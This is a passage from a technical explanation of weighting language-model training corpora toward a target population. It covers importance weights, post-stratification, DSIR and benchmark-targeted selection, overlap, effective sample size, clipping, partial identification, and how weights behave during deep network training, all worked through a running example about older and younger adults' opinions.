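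Consent reduces one risk but adds another, because somebody now holds a file linking people's words to, say, their disability or gender identity. The people who would suffer most from a leak have the strongest reason to decline, so the verified writers would be a selected sample too.

A community can also keep its own collection and decide who may use it. Deas and colleagues used the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a set of speech transcripts, as an example of natural speech. Its origin is known, but it gave them only 11,787 mostly short documents, while C4 has 365 million. Linguists compiled it, so it isn't an example of community control. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text without the consent and participation of speakers may increase privacy risks and spread misleading portrayals. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that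 answer in mainstream English, so speakers may want a model to understand their variety without writing in it. Members can disagree about what a fair portrayal is. When the three annotators judged whether texts reinforced stereotypes, they agreed no more often than chance.

A researcher can measure a classifier's sensitivity with even a small collection of documents known to come from the group, by running the classifier on them and counting how many it detects. This avoids searching thousands of unflagged documents for ones the classifier missed. The collection has to resemble the text the researcher plans to label, because a classifier that finds 90% of a group's forum posts may find a much smaller share of the group's recorded conversations.

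## Computing weights that make the corpus resemble the target

A developer who has labelled documents by group, or who at least has a sample of text from the target population, can calculate how much each document should count. The importance weight of a document x is

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_corpus(x),

where p_target(x) is the probability of drawing x at random from the target population's text and p_corpus(x) is the probability of drawing it from the corpus. A document three times as common in the target as in the corpus gets a weight of 3.

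### Why the weighted corpus loss equals the target loss

Let ℓ(x) be the model's penalty on document x, summed over its tokens. The developer wants the model with the lowest average penalty on the target's documents, but can only draw documents from the corpus. Two lines of algebra connect the two:

target loss = Σ p_target(x) ℓ(x)

= Σ p_corpus(x) × [p_target(x) / p_corpus(x)] × ℓ(x) = corpus average of w(x) ℓ(x).

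The second line only multiplies and divides by p_corpus(x), so it holds whenever every document that could appear in the target could also appear in the corpus. *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (Grangier and Iter, 2021) derives this for language models from importance sampling, an older statistical technique. It also shows that multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so the developer needs the weights only up to a constant factor.

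The weight also reverses the selection described earlier. Rearranging Bayes' rule for the texts that survived gives w = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | text), the form that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) uses for data that passed through a selection step. In the running example, an older adult's opinion was one nineteenth as likely to survive, so its weight should be 19 times as large, the ratio of 10 to 0.526.

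With these weights, the 35 yes answers from older adults count as 350 and the 285 from younger adults count as 150. All 1,000 documents still have a total weight of 1,000, because each age group now contributes 500. The average weighted penalty at the word "agree" or "disagree" becomes

L(q) = −0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.5. A predictor that has learned the weighted corpus perfectly therefore gives 50% instead of 32%.

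These weights depend only on age, although the formula uses the probability of a whole document. That probability is the share of the document's group multiplied by the probability of the document within that group. If the second factor is the same in the corpus and the target, it cancels and leaves the ratio of group shares. The method therefore assumes that the features used for weighting capture every relevant difference between the two populations. In this example, it assumes that the older adults who wrote the 50 documents answer yes as often as older adults who wrote nothing, which nobody can check from the corpus alone.

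### Weighting by group shares

Survey researchers call this kind of correction post-stratification. They estimate a quantity in each subgroup, then average the estimates, weighting each by its subgroup's true share of the population. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, the same answer as the weights of 10 and 0.526.

Weighting on several characteristics is harder, because the researcher needs the population share of every combination. Suppose half of a population is older and 30% are graduates. Without a table of education by age, a researcher might assume the two are unrelated and estimate that 15% of the population are older graduates. If the true figure is 8%, older graduates will get almost twice the weight they should.

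Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested post-stratification on the tweets of 6.06 million users in 2,041 US counties. They used the language of the tweets to predict four county statistics: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health. The researchers didn't know the users' age, gender, income or education, so they estimated these from the tweets, then weighted users to match the census. The standard methods didn't improve the predictions and often made them worse.

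One reason was sparse data. The census tables have 11 age bands, two genders, ten income bands and two levels of education, which makes 440 combinations. A county could enter the study with as few as 100 users, which would leave most combinations empty, and an empty one can't receive a weight. The other reason was that the estimated characteristics varied less than the real ones, so too few people landed in the extreme bands.

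Errors in the income estimates may also have pushed the correction in the wrong direction. The average county had a median income of $48,280 in the census, and the estimate for its Twitter users was $36,437. A national survey by Pew, a polling organisation, implies about $58,660 for Twitter users. If Pew's figure describes this sample better, weighting by estimated income would give extra weight to high earners, who were already overrepresented. The two Twitter figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew's is national and the researchers had to work it out from income bands.

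After Giorgi and colleagues restored the spread of the estimates, merged sparse groups and smoothed the rest, the share of variation that the model explained was higher than with no weighting, by 53% for life satisfaction and by 17.8% on average across the four statistics. So post-stratification can work with inferred labels, but it needs these repairs. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) instead estimates from the data how likely each group is to be on Twitter, which gives the denominator of the selection formula.

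### Weights for documents without group labels

Most web documents have no label, and a developer can't measure p_target(x) for a whole document by counting, because nearly every long document occurs only once. But the weight is a ratio, which can be estimated without knowing its numerator or denominator. The methods below need only a sample of text from the target.

A developer can train a classifier to tell the target sample from ordinary corpus documents. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a document a probability f of coming from the target, the document's weight is the odds f / (1 − f), so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) uses this method to pick training examples that resemble a new domain. Small errors in high probabilities change the weights greatly,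 since 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999. The classifier's probabilities therefore have to be accurate, not just in the right order.

GPT-3's quality filter also relied on a classifier. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* that such a filter doesn't guarantee that the selected documents are distributed like the target.

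Another option is to compare two language models, one trained on the target and one on the general corpus. Subtracting the general model's log probability for a document from the target model's gives an estimate of the logarithm of the document's weight. In 2010, Robert Moore and William Lewis proposed ranking text by this difference. Developers who use their method usually keep the documents above a threshold and drop the rest. Grangier and Iter show that this amounts to rounding each importance weight to 0 or 1.

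Rounding makes a large difference when the aim is to describe a population. If the developer in the running example kept only documents with a weight above 1, only the 50 documents by older adults would remain, and the estimate would be 70%. The error would be 20 points, compared with 18 points without any correction. Grangier and Iter do see an advantage in rounding, because it limits the effect of extreme weights that come from overfitting to a small target sample.

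The method is also somewhat circular, since it needs a good language model of the target, which is what the developer wanted to build. In practice, developers take a general model and train it briefly on the target sample. Without this training the two models would be identical and every weight would be 1, but too much training makes the model memorise the sample, so that only documents closely resembling it get much weight. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses differences in log-likelihood between models to set the proportions of whole domains in a training mixture, which requires far fewer weights than scoring each document separately.

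A developer can also sort documents into clusters by subject and style and treat each cluster like a demographic group. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, divided C4 into 1,024 clusters and weighted each by its frequency in a target sample divided by its frequency in C4. They assumed that documents within a cluster are distributed alike in both sets. This is more plausible when the clusters are small, but smaller clusters mean more weights to estimate from the same sample. With 1,024 clusters, a target sample of 1,000 documents would average about one document per cluster.

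They tested the method on nine kinds of text, including legal documents and parliamentary proceedings, and measured how well each model predicted unseen text of that kind. After a final round of training on one million tokens of the target text, a small model trained on the weighted corpus outperformed a model six times its size trained on unweighted C4. This measure is more relevant to describing a population than a quiz score, because it tests prediction of the target's own text. The targets were genres, though, and a genre may be easier to recognise from its subject matter than a group of people.

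### DSIR: matching word frequencies

Xie and colleagues made the calculation practical for billions of documents by reducing each one to counts of its words. Their method, Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words in a document. A hash function then assigns each item to one of 10,000 slots in a fixed and effectively arbitrary way. "Alice is eating" has three words and two pairs, so it adds five counts to the slots.

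DSIR next measures how often each slot occurs in the target sample and in the raw corpus. If a slot makes up 0.2% of the target and 0.1% of the corpus, each occurrence doubles a document's weight. A document's weight is the product of these ratios over all its items. DSIR then draws the desired number of documents at random, without repeats, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The last condition limits how far DSIR can shift a corpus. If a developer drew 500 documents from the running example this way, at most 50 of them (10%) could be by older adults, however large the weights on those documents were.

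DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of text, in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. The researchers then continued training the 2019 model RoBERTa on text selected for eight classification tasks in computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. The average score was 83.8 with DSIR, 82.6 with random selection and 83.5 with collections assembled by experts. On two of the tasks, DSIR's scores varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation above two points, so it's safer to conclude that DSIR matched the experts than that it beat them.

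They also trained models from scratch with Wikipedia and books as the target. On GLUE, a set of language tests, DSIR averaged 82.3%, compared with 80.3% for random selection and 79.9% for the GPT-3 filter. Taking the highest-weighted documents instead of drawing at random by weight lowered DSIR's score to 81.4%. So the random draw, which keeps some documents with moderate weights, seems to help.

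Xie and colleagues also measured how much closer each selection came to the target's word frequencies than a random selection did, which requires no model training. Across eight selection methods, this measure correlated at 0.82 with average performance on the eight classification tasks. A developer weighting toward a population could use the same measure to compare the weighted corpus with a sample of the population's text that wasn't used to compute the weights. However, matching word frequencies doesn't mean matching opinions, since "I support the reform" and "I oppose the reform" differ by one word.

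### What has replaced DSIR

DSIR did less well in a retest with larger models. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on text selected to resemble seven multiple-choice benchmarks. On text from FineWeb-Edu, DSIR raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 59.1% with random selection to 60.2%, but left the larger model's unchanged at 62.8%. The researchers' own filter, which removes documents that pull the corpus's word frequencies away from the target's, reached 61.9% with the smaller model and 64.6% with the larger. On four benchmarks outside the target, DSIR did worse than random selection in every setting.

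Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's shortfall to a bias related to document length. Such a bias is likely because DSIR multiplies together a ratio for each item in a document. If each item is 5% more common in the target than in the corpus, a document of 100 items gets a weight of about 130, and one of 200 items gets about 17,000. The problem was probably smaller in the original study, which used the Pile in pieces of 128 words.

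*CRAFT* (2026) describes DSIR's features as surface-level and lists newer methods that select documents by how they would change a model's parameters, or by their distance from the target in a numerical representation of meaning. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranks documents by whether they activate the same parts of an existing model as the target examples do, and reports an average improvement of 4.9% over random selection across six benchmarks. DSIR is still used as a baseline, for example in *Aligning the Query Space* (2026), which uses 10,000 Wikipedia passages as the target.

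Documents that score well individually can still make a poor mixture. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) warns that methods which score documents by importance may not account for the overall distribution of the documents they select. For example, if the thousand documents closest to the target are all about pensions, a developer who keeps only those will lose the other topics the population writes about.

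### Weighting toward benchmarks

Most of this recent work targets tests of ability rather than a population. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every selection method has a target, and that developers usually approach theirs indirectly by adjusting a filter until benchmark scores go up. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), makes the target explicit. BETR ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a simple classifier to recognise the top 10% in the full collection.

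Over 500 training runs, BETR needed on average about half as much computation as a strong existing filter to reach the same scores on ten standard benchmarks. In its largest test on one collection, it scored 66.5% on those benchmarks, against 64.8% for the filter. On 39 other benchmarks, BETR scored lower, at 44.2% against 46.3%. Models trained on text chosen for a single benchmark had even more uneven scores. A model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, scored 15.6% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, compared with 48.8% for a model trained on text chosen for TriviaQA.

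These results show that selection moves a model toward its target but sometimes makes it worse at everything else. Within one corpus, Kim and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on the targeted benchmarks rose almost linearly as word frequencies came closer to those of the benchmarks, while accuracy on other benchmarks showed no trend. Weighting toward a population could use the same mechanism. Xie and colleagues suggest using DSIR to collect more text from underrepresented groups, but they didn't test this.

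The same mechanism can make a corpus less representative when the target is a benchmark. Suppose a developer keeps the 100 documents in the running example that most resemble exam questions, and 98 of them are by younger adults and two by older adults. Older adults' share falls from 5% to 2%, which is equivalent to giving their documents an average weight of 0.4, although matching the population would require a weight of 10. If opinions within each group stay the same, the estimate falls from 32% to 30.8%.

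These numbers are invented, and the BETR researchers measured what models could do, not who wrote the selected documents. But BETR's score has no term that preserves a group's share. A document scores highly if it is close to any single benchmark question, which the researchers found worked better than scoring by average similarity to all of them. GPT-3's quality filter also favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas, which shows that a filter meant to select good text can change whose text remains.

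The effect may be smaller for large models. In the BETR experiments, small models did best when trained on the top 3% of the text, and the largest did best on about the top 30%. Keeping more of the text should keep more of a small group's documents.

A developer who wants both high scores and a representative corpus might filter first and weight afterwards. In the example, the two remaining documents by older adults would each get a weight of 25, bringing their share back to 50%. But those two survived the filter because they read like exam questions, so they may not represent what other older adults write. In that case, the filter would have broken the assumption behind the weights.

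## Checking whether the corpus contains enough of the target population

Weights change how much each document counts, but they can't supply documents that the corpus lacks. Weighting therefore works only under a condition that statisticians call overlap, which says that every kind of text in the target must also occur in the corpus. In symbols,

p_corpus(x) > 0 wherever p_target(x) > 0.

Reweighting requires the corpus to contain every kind of text that the target population produces. The corpus can also contain other kinds, because they get a weight of 0. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) gives this coverage requirement for weighting methods in general, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) notes that causal inference researchers call it positivity.

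### What happens without overlap

Suppose older adults are still half of the target but wrote none of the 1,000 documents. Their weight would be 0.5 divided by 0, which is undefined, and substituting a finite weight wouldn't help because there are no documents to apply it to. The weighted loss then covers only younger adults, so the estimate is their 30%.

The average weight over the corpus equals the share of the target population that the corpus covers, so it is 1 when overlap holds and lower when part of the population is missing. Here, younger adults make up half of the target but all of the corpus, so each document gets a weight of 0.5 and the average is also 0.5. Developers often rescale weights to average 1, which removes this warning.

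Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that an average over the target is arbitrary if the corpus gives part of the target zero probability. For example, if the corpus contains no text from older adults, it is consistent with 0%, 70% or 100% of them answering yes.

A random sample can miss a population even when the corpus contains many documents by its members. If a developer checks 1,000 random documents and finds none by older adults, such documents could still make up as much as 0.3% of the corpus (at 95% confidence). In a corpus of a billion documents, that would be three million, so a wider search is worthwhile.

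### Effective sample size

Overlap requires only more than zero, so 50 documents satisfy it, and so would one. The precision of a weighted estimate also depends on how unequal the weights are. In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced a measure of the precision lost to unequal weights, which *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) applies to data on gravitational waves:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

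If all weights are equal, this gives the actual number of documents. In the running example, 50 weights of 10 and 950 weights of 0.526 add up to 1,000, so the numerator is 1,000,000. The denominator is 50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526², or about 5,263. The result is 190, so the 1,000 weighted documents are about as informative as 190 drawn evenly from the target. The 50 documents by older adults account for 95% of the denominator.

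With 190 documents and a true share of 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 3.6 points. Calculating it separately for each age group gives 3.3 points. *balance* (2023), which describes software for adjusting survey samples, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. Here people with large weights say yes more often, so the formula is only an approximation and the two figures differ.

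Effective sample size can fail badly as a measure when a few documents should have enormous weights. Suppose one document in 10,000 should have a weight of 5,000 and all the others a weight of 0.5. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 90% chance of containing none of the heavy ones. Its weights are then all equal, so its effective size is 1,000, the highest possible, even though the sample is missing half of the target population. If the sample happens to contain one heavy document, its effective size is 1.2. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that the measure becomes unreliable for weights like these, based on an estimate of how extreme the largest weights are.

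### Clipping large weights

A developer can keep a few documents from dominating by clipping, which means lowering every weight above some limit to that limit. With a limit of 4, the weights add up to 50 × 4 + 950 × 0.526 = 700, their squares add up to 1,063, and the effective size rises to 461. But older adults then make up only 29% of the total weight (200 of 700) instead of half, so the estimate falls to 0.286 × 70% + 0.714 × 30% = 41%.

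Segovia-Martín and colleagues describe a gentler alternative called flattening, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The table includes the square root, which is a power of 1/2.

| Method | Weight on an older adult's document | Weight on a younger adult's document | Effective sample size | Estimated share of yes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 32% | 1.4 |
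| Square root of the weights | 3.16 | 0.73 | 718 | 37% | 1.7 |
| Clipping at 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 461 | 41% | 2.1 |
| Full weights | 10 | 0.53 | 190 | 50% | 3.3 |

Clipping reduces variance but adds bias. In this example it is a poor trade because it reduces the standard error by 1.2 points and moves the estimate almost 9 points away from the truth. Collecting a hundred times as many documents in the same way would make the standard error negligible but leave the clipped estimate at 41%.

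With these numbers of documents, clipping at 4 gives a smaller error on average only if the two groups' shares of yes differ by less than about 13 points. The developer has to estimate that difference from the same 50 documents, with a standard error of about 7 points, so an observed gap of 40 points is good evidence against clipping. If the corpus had only five documents from older adults, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the developer could hardly tell whether clipping would help.

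Segovia-Martín and colleagues clip the weights and also make predictions less confident where text is scarce. Their method multiplies the evidence about a group by min(C × p_corpus / p_target, 1), where C is the limit on the weights. With a limit of 4, this factor is 0.4 for older adults and 1 for younger ones. If the corpus had no text by older adults, the factor would be 0 and the method would give every possible answer the same probability. The method was built for classifiers, and ordinary language model training has no such step.

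### Why more features make overlap harder

Weighting on age assumes that older adults who write resemble those who don't. This assumption is more plausible if the researcher also weights on education, region, health and other characteristics, because people who share many characteristics are more likely to think alike. But narrower groups are also more likely to have no members in the corpus. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines this tension in medical and social studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't.

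Small differences between the corpus and the target population add up when a developer weights on many features. Suppose the features are unrelated yes/no traits, each true of 60% of the target's documents and 40% of the corpus's. Weighting on one feature gives documents with the trait a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.67, which reduces the effective size of 1,000 documents to about 857. The weights for separate features multiply, so with ten features the largest weight is about 58 and the effective size is about 214. With 30 features, the effective size is about 10.

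D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version of this. They mix the two populations and consider the probability that a case with given features comes from one of them, which they require to stay between η and 1 − η. If the mix is half and half, η = 0.1 means that all weights lie between one ninth and 9. For p unrelated features with a variance of at most V, the average difference between the two populations can then be no larger than

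√(V × B / p), where B = 1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4.

For yes/no features, V is at most 0.25, so the populations can differ by at most 13 percentage points on average across 100 features and 1.3 points across 10,000. Real features are usually related to one another, which loosens the limit. The limit also matters less if only a few of the features influence who writes.

By the proof, the more accurately a classifier can tell target documents from corpus documents, the less the two sets overlap. If it is 99% accurate on an equal mix of the two, at most 10% of the documents in the mix can have weights between 1/9 and 9.

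A developer who finds poor overlap can drop the parts of the target population that the corpus doesn't cover, which statisticians call trimming. D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming changes the quantity being estimated, unless the excluded cases are like the rest in the respect that matters. A figure for "adults who resemble people who post online" may be accurate, but it doesn't describe all adults. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) recommends describing the covered region in terms policymakers can understand, so that they know which cases a study is valid for.

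Another remedy is to use fewer features. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, prove that this raises the expected effective sample size but introduces bias. The bias can be large if the two populations differ on the dropped features and the remaining features predict the outcome poorly. In one simulation, the outcome depended on two of twelve features. With 50 training examples, reducing the features to one well-chosen combination gave an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.26 for both ordinary weighting and no weighting. In a second simulation the bias ruined the predictions, and on real data the method helped only sometimes.

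If we dropped age from the weighting in the running example, every document would have a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 1,000, the maximum, and the estimate would go back to 32%. So a high effective sample size isn't evidence that the weights are right. Broad categories can also hide gaps in the corpus. If people aged 65 to 74 wrote all 50 documents by older adults, the category "65 and over" has overlap even though nobody over 74 wrote anything.

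### When a group left no text

Even if older adults wrote none of the corpus, it limits the possible share of the target population that would answer yes. Younger adults make up half of that population and 30% of them answer yes, which contributes 15 percentage points. The older half contributes between 0 points, if none would say yes, and 50 points, if all would. The true share is therefore between 15% and 65%.

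The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of analysis, which econometricians call partial identification because the data narrow down the answer without settling it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the width of the range equals the share of the population with missing answers, here 50%. More data of the same kind don't narrow it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that such ranges shrink only with better data, such as data with fewer missing answers.

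A language model's output doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because the model gives probabilities for any prompt, whether or not any training document resembled it. The predictor in the example outputs yes 30% of the time when given only the question. When prompted to answer as a pensioner, it may reproduce the outsiders' version from the earlier example, in which pensioners say yes 95% of the time. The estimate for the whole target would then be 62.5%. Both 30% and 62.5% lie within the range, and nothing in the corpus shows which is closer to the truth.

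Researchers who want a single number often assume that missing answers resemble the observed ones. That assumption gives 30% here, the same as the uncorrected predictor's estimate. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, objects that nobody can test the assumption with the available data. If a decision requires one number and no assumption is credible, he suggests using the midpoint of the range, because it minimises the largest possible bias. The midpoint here is 40%, which is off by at most 25 points, while 30% could be off by 35.

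A wide range correctly describes what the data show, although William Cochran, a statistician who helped propose a similar worst-case approach to surveys in 1954, later thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Researchers can narrow the range with assumptions they are willing to defend. If they have grounds to believe that between 50% and 80% of older adults would say yes, the range for the target becomes 40% to 55%. Stronger assumptions make the conclusions less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

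The range is narrow when the missing group is small. A group that is 2% of the target population can change the overall figure by at most 2 percentage points, though the figure for the group itself could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Inferring an absent group from similar ones

A capable model might not need text from older adults, because it could infer their views from people like them. Suppose 70% of younger homeowners and 20% of younger renters say yes and, according to census tables, 80% of older adults own their home. Applying the younger adults' rates to the older adults gives 60%, and the estimate for the whole target population is 45%. This is much closer to the true 50% than the uncorrected 30%.

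The inference assumes that age makes no difference to the answer among homeowners or among renters. D'Amour and colleagues describe the general case, in which the outcome depends on a person's features only through some summary, such as home ownership, so overlap is needed only on that summary. The assumption is partly wrong in the example, since older adults say yes 70% of the time, not 60%, but a researcher with only younger adults' text couldn't find that out.

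Missing groups that lie between observed ones are easier to infer than groups at the edge of the data. If 20% of people say yes at age 30, 30% at 45 and 40% at 60, an estimate for people of 50 is fairly safe. At 75, the share might be 50% if the trend continues, 40% if it levels off, or 65% if it speeds up, and all three fit the observed ages. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) illustrates this with several curves that agree wherever there are data and diverge beyond them. With many features, almost every group is at the edge on at least one of them, and *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that the condition for safe interpolation is then hard to meet.

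A researcher can test the method by holding out a group that did write, predicting its answers from the other groups, and comparing the predictions with its actual answers. Success is encouraging but not conclusive, because the absent group differs from every tested group at least in not having written. A model may also transfer grammar well between related languages without transferring opinions well between age groups.

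Data can sometimes refute the assumption of similarity. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie somewhere in the ranges 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, because some outcomes are unknown. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%, where all three ranges overlap. A researcher could compare ranges for older adults in three regions in the same way, provided that some of them wrote. If the three ranges had no value in common, the regions couldn't all be alike, but a common value wouldn't show that they are.

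Knowledge from outside the corpus can also help. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) handles medical studies that lack some kinds of patients by combining a statistical estimate for the patients in the study with a simulation, built on outside knowledge, for the others. This recovered the right answer in a simulated test and in an example about testing for sexually transmitted infections, but only when the simulation model was carefully chosen. For older adults, the outside knowledge might come from an earlier survey or a study of how opinions change with age.

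### Deciding whether to weight, clip or decline

Government statisticians have rules for estimates that rest on too little data. The US National Center for Health Statistics withholds a percentage if either the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30, according to a presentation published by FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to one of the centre's surveys, also tells analysts to check the width of the confidence interval. In its tables, CDC replaces unreliable figures with an asterisk.

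The same threshold is a reasonable minimum for text, but a developer should apply it to each group as well as to the whole corpus. If older adults had written only 8 of the 1,000 documents, each of those 8 would get a weight of 62.5, and the effective sample size would be about 32. The corpus would pass, even though eight documents would represent half of the target population. Counting authors is also better than counting documents, since one person may have written several. The threshold comes from surveys that choose people at random, and a corpus isn't a random sample, so a corpus that passes may still contain too little of the target population.

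| Text from the group | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | At least 30 authors in every important group, and a standard error small enough for the purpose | Use full weights and report the effective sample size |
| Thin | Some authors, but fewer than 30, or a standard error that is too large | Clip, report the estimate with and without clipping, and give a wide interval |
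| Absent | No authors after a search of the full corpus | Report the worst-case range or decline to answer, and collect data from the group |

A group with only a few documents can be almost as uninformative as a group with none. With five documents by older adults, the full-weight estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 95% interval would be roughly 40 points wide, compared with 50 points for no documents. For some groups, such as speakers of African American Language, other people may have written most of the text that appears to be theirs. In that case, the group belongs one row lower in the table.

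If the absent group is large, collecting a little data from its members helps far more than a larger crawl. Surveying 50 randomly chosen older adults would replace the 50-point range with a 95% interval about 13 points wide, while another million documents by younger adults would not narrow the range.

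## What weights and repeated documents do during training

Weighting changes the loss so that it is lowest when the model's predictions are right for the target population. Whether training reaches that point also depends on the network. If a network is large enough to predict every training example almost perfectly, its loss on each one is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by ten still leaves it close to zero. A correct weight may then have little effect on the finished model.

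### Weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 5,000 of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. During training, they measured the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs.

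Early in training, models trained with a heavier weight on dogs labeled more images "dog". The differences then shrank, and by the end the share of images labeled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights but different random starting values. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine starts, which removes some of the randomness. But changing the weights seems to have mattered little more than changing the starting values.

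Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of weights fade when they trained the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the fading took over 100 epochs. Developers usually stop after three or four, so the weights would still have had an effect in ordinary use.

Part of the effect also survived when the researchers added L2 regularisation, which keeps parameters small by penalising the sum of their squares. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, so a weight of 10 no longer makes an example count ten times. In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) found that L2 regularisation helped only when the training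 classes were balanced, which is when a developer least needs weights.

### Why the effect fades

Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further just by making all its scores more extreme. An example's penalty is then roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, the amount by which the score favours the right label. With a weight of 10, the penalty becomes

10 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.3)),

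because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3. This matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 100.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a version of this for linear models. If a line can separate the two classes, the weights change how fast training approaches its final dividing line but not the line's position, which is determined by the examples closest to it. If no line can separate the classes, the weights do determine the solution on the inseparable part of the data, and their effect lasts no matter how long training continues.

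*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the shape of the loss and replaces it with one whose penalty falls more slowly as the margin m grows, for example as 1/m. A weight of 10 then gives 10/m, the same penalty as a margin one tenth as large, no matter how large the margins become. In image tests where the networks fitted all their training data, this loss with weights improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

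This remedy has two drawbacks for describing a population. In the theoretical analysis, the weight that worked for an outnumbered group was the cube of the imbalance, which would be 6,859 for a group outnumbered 19 to 1, as older adults are in the running example. A developer who used a loss other than cross-entropy also could no longer read the share of yes answers directly from the model's probabilities, and higher accuracy would not make up for that.

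### Whether language models have the same problem

Weights probably keep their effect in ordinary pretraining. The 1,000 documents in the running example are identical until the answer, so no network can predict every answer correctly. The weighted loss is lowest at a prediction of 50%, however large the network is, as in Xu and colleagues' inseparable case.

Real documents differ from one another, though. If each one began with its author's name, a large network could memorise which answer goes with which name. Byrd and Lipton tested something similar by giving 5% of their training images the wrong label. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the effect of the weights still faded. So uncertainty about the next word preserves the weights' effect only if the network has no opportunity to memorise. In pretraining it usually has little, since most documents appear about once. The argument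 fails when a developer repeats a text many times or trains a model on a small dataset for many epochs.

The most direct test is in *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for each token of mathematics. Two runs used the same documents, but one weighted both kinds of text equally and the other doubled the loss on mathematics after a warm-up period. Doubling the weight raised the final score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 31.40 to 32.27.

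The weights clearly still mattered at the end of training, at least for mathematics. Most of the results come from single runs, so the gain of less than a point on MMLU could be chance. The study measured test scores, so it doesn't show that doubling a group's weight gives its opinions the intended share. It also proposes setting the weights automatically from each domain's current loss, but this method is unsuitable for weighting towards a population because it would replace the population weights with its own. *SoftDedup* (2024) showed common text to the model less often, and larger differences in sampling weight also lowered the average perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

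A weight can also seem to have no effect when nothing is wrong. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show for one family of models that weights matter when the model can't represent the true relationship and may be unnecessary when it can. Suppose the documents in the running example make the writer's age plain. A capable predictor could learn that 70% of older and 30% of younger adults say yes, whatever the weights. The weights would change only its answer to a prompt that leaves the age open. A developer who tests only prompts that state an age might wrongly conclude that the weighting had failed.

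### Multiplying the loss or showing a document more often

A developer can apply a weight of 10 by multiplying a document's loss by 10 or by showing the document ten times as often. For the same model parameters, both methods give the same average gradient, which determines the direction and size of the change training makes to them. But training estimates the gradient from small batches of documents, and *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that one method's estimates can be much noisier than the other's.

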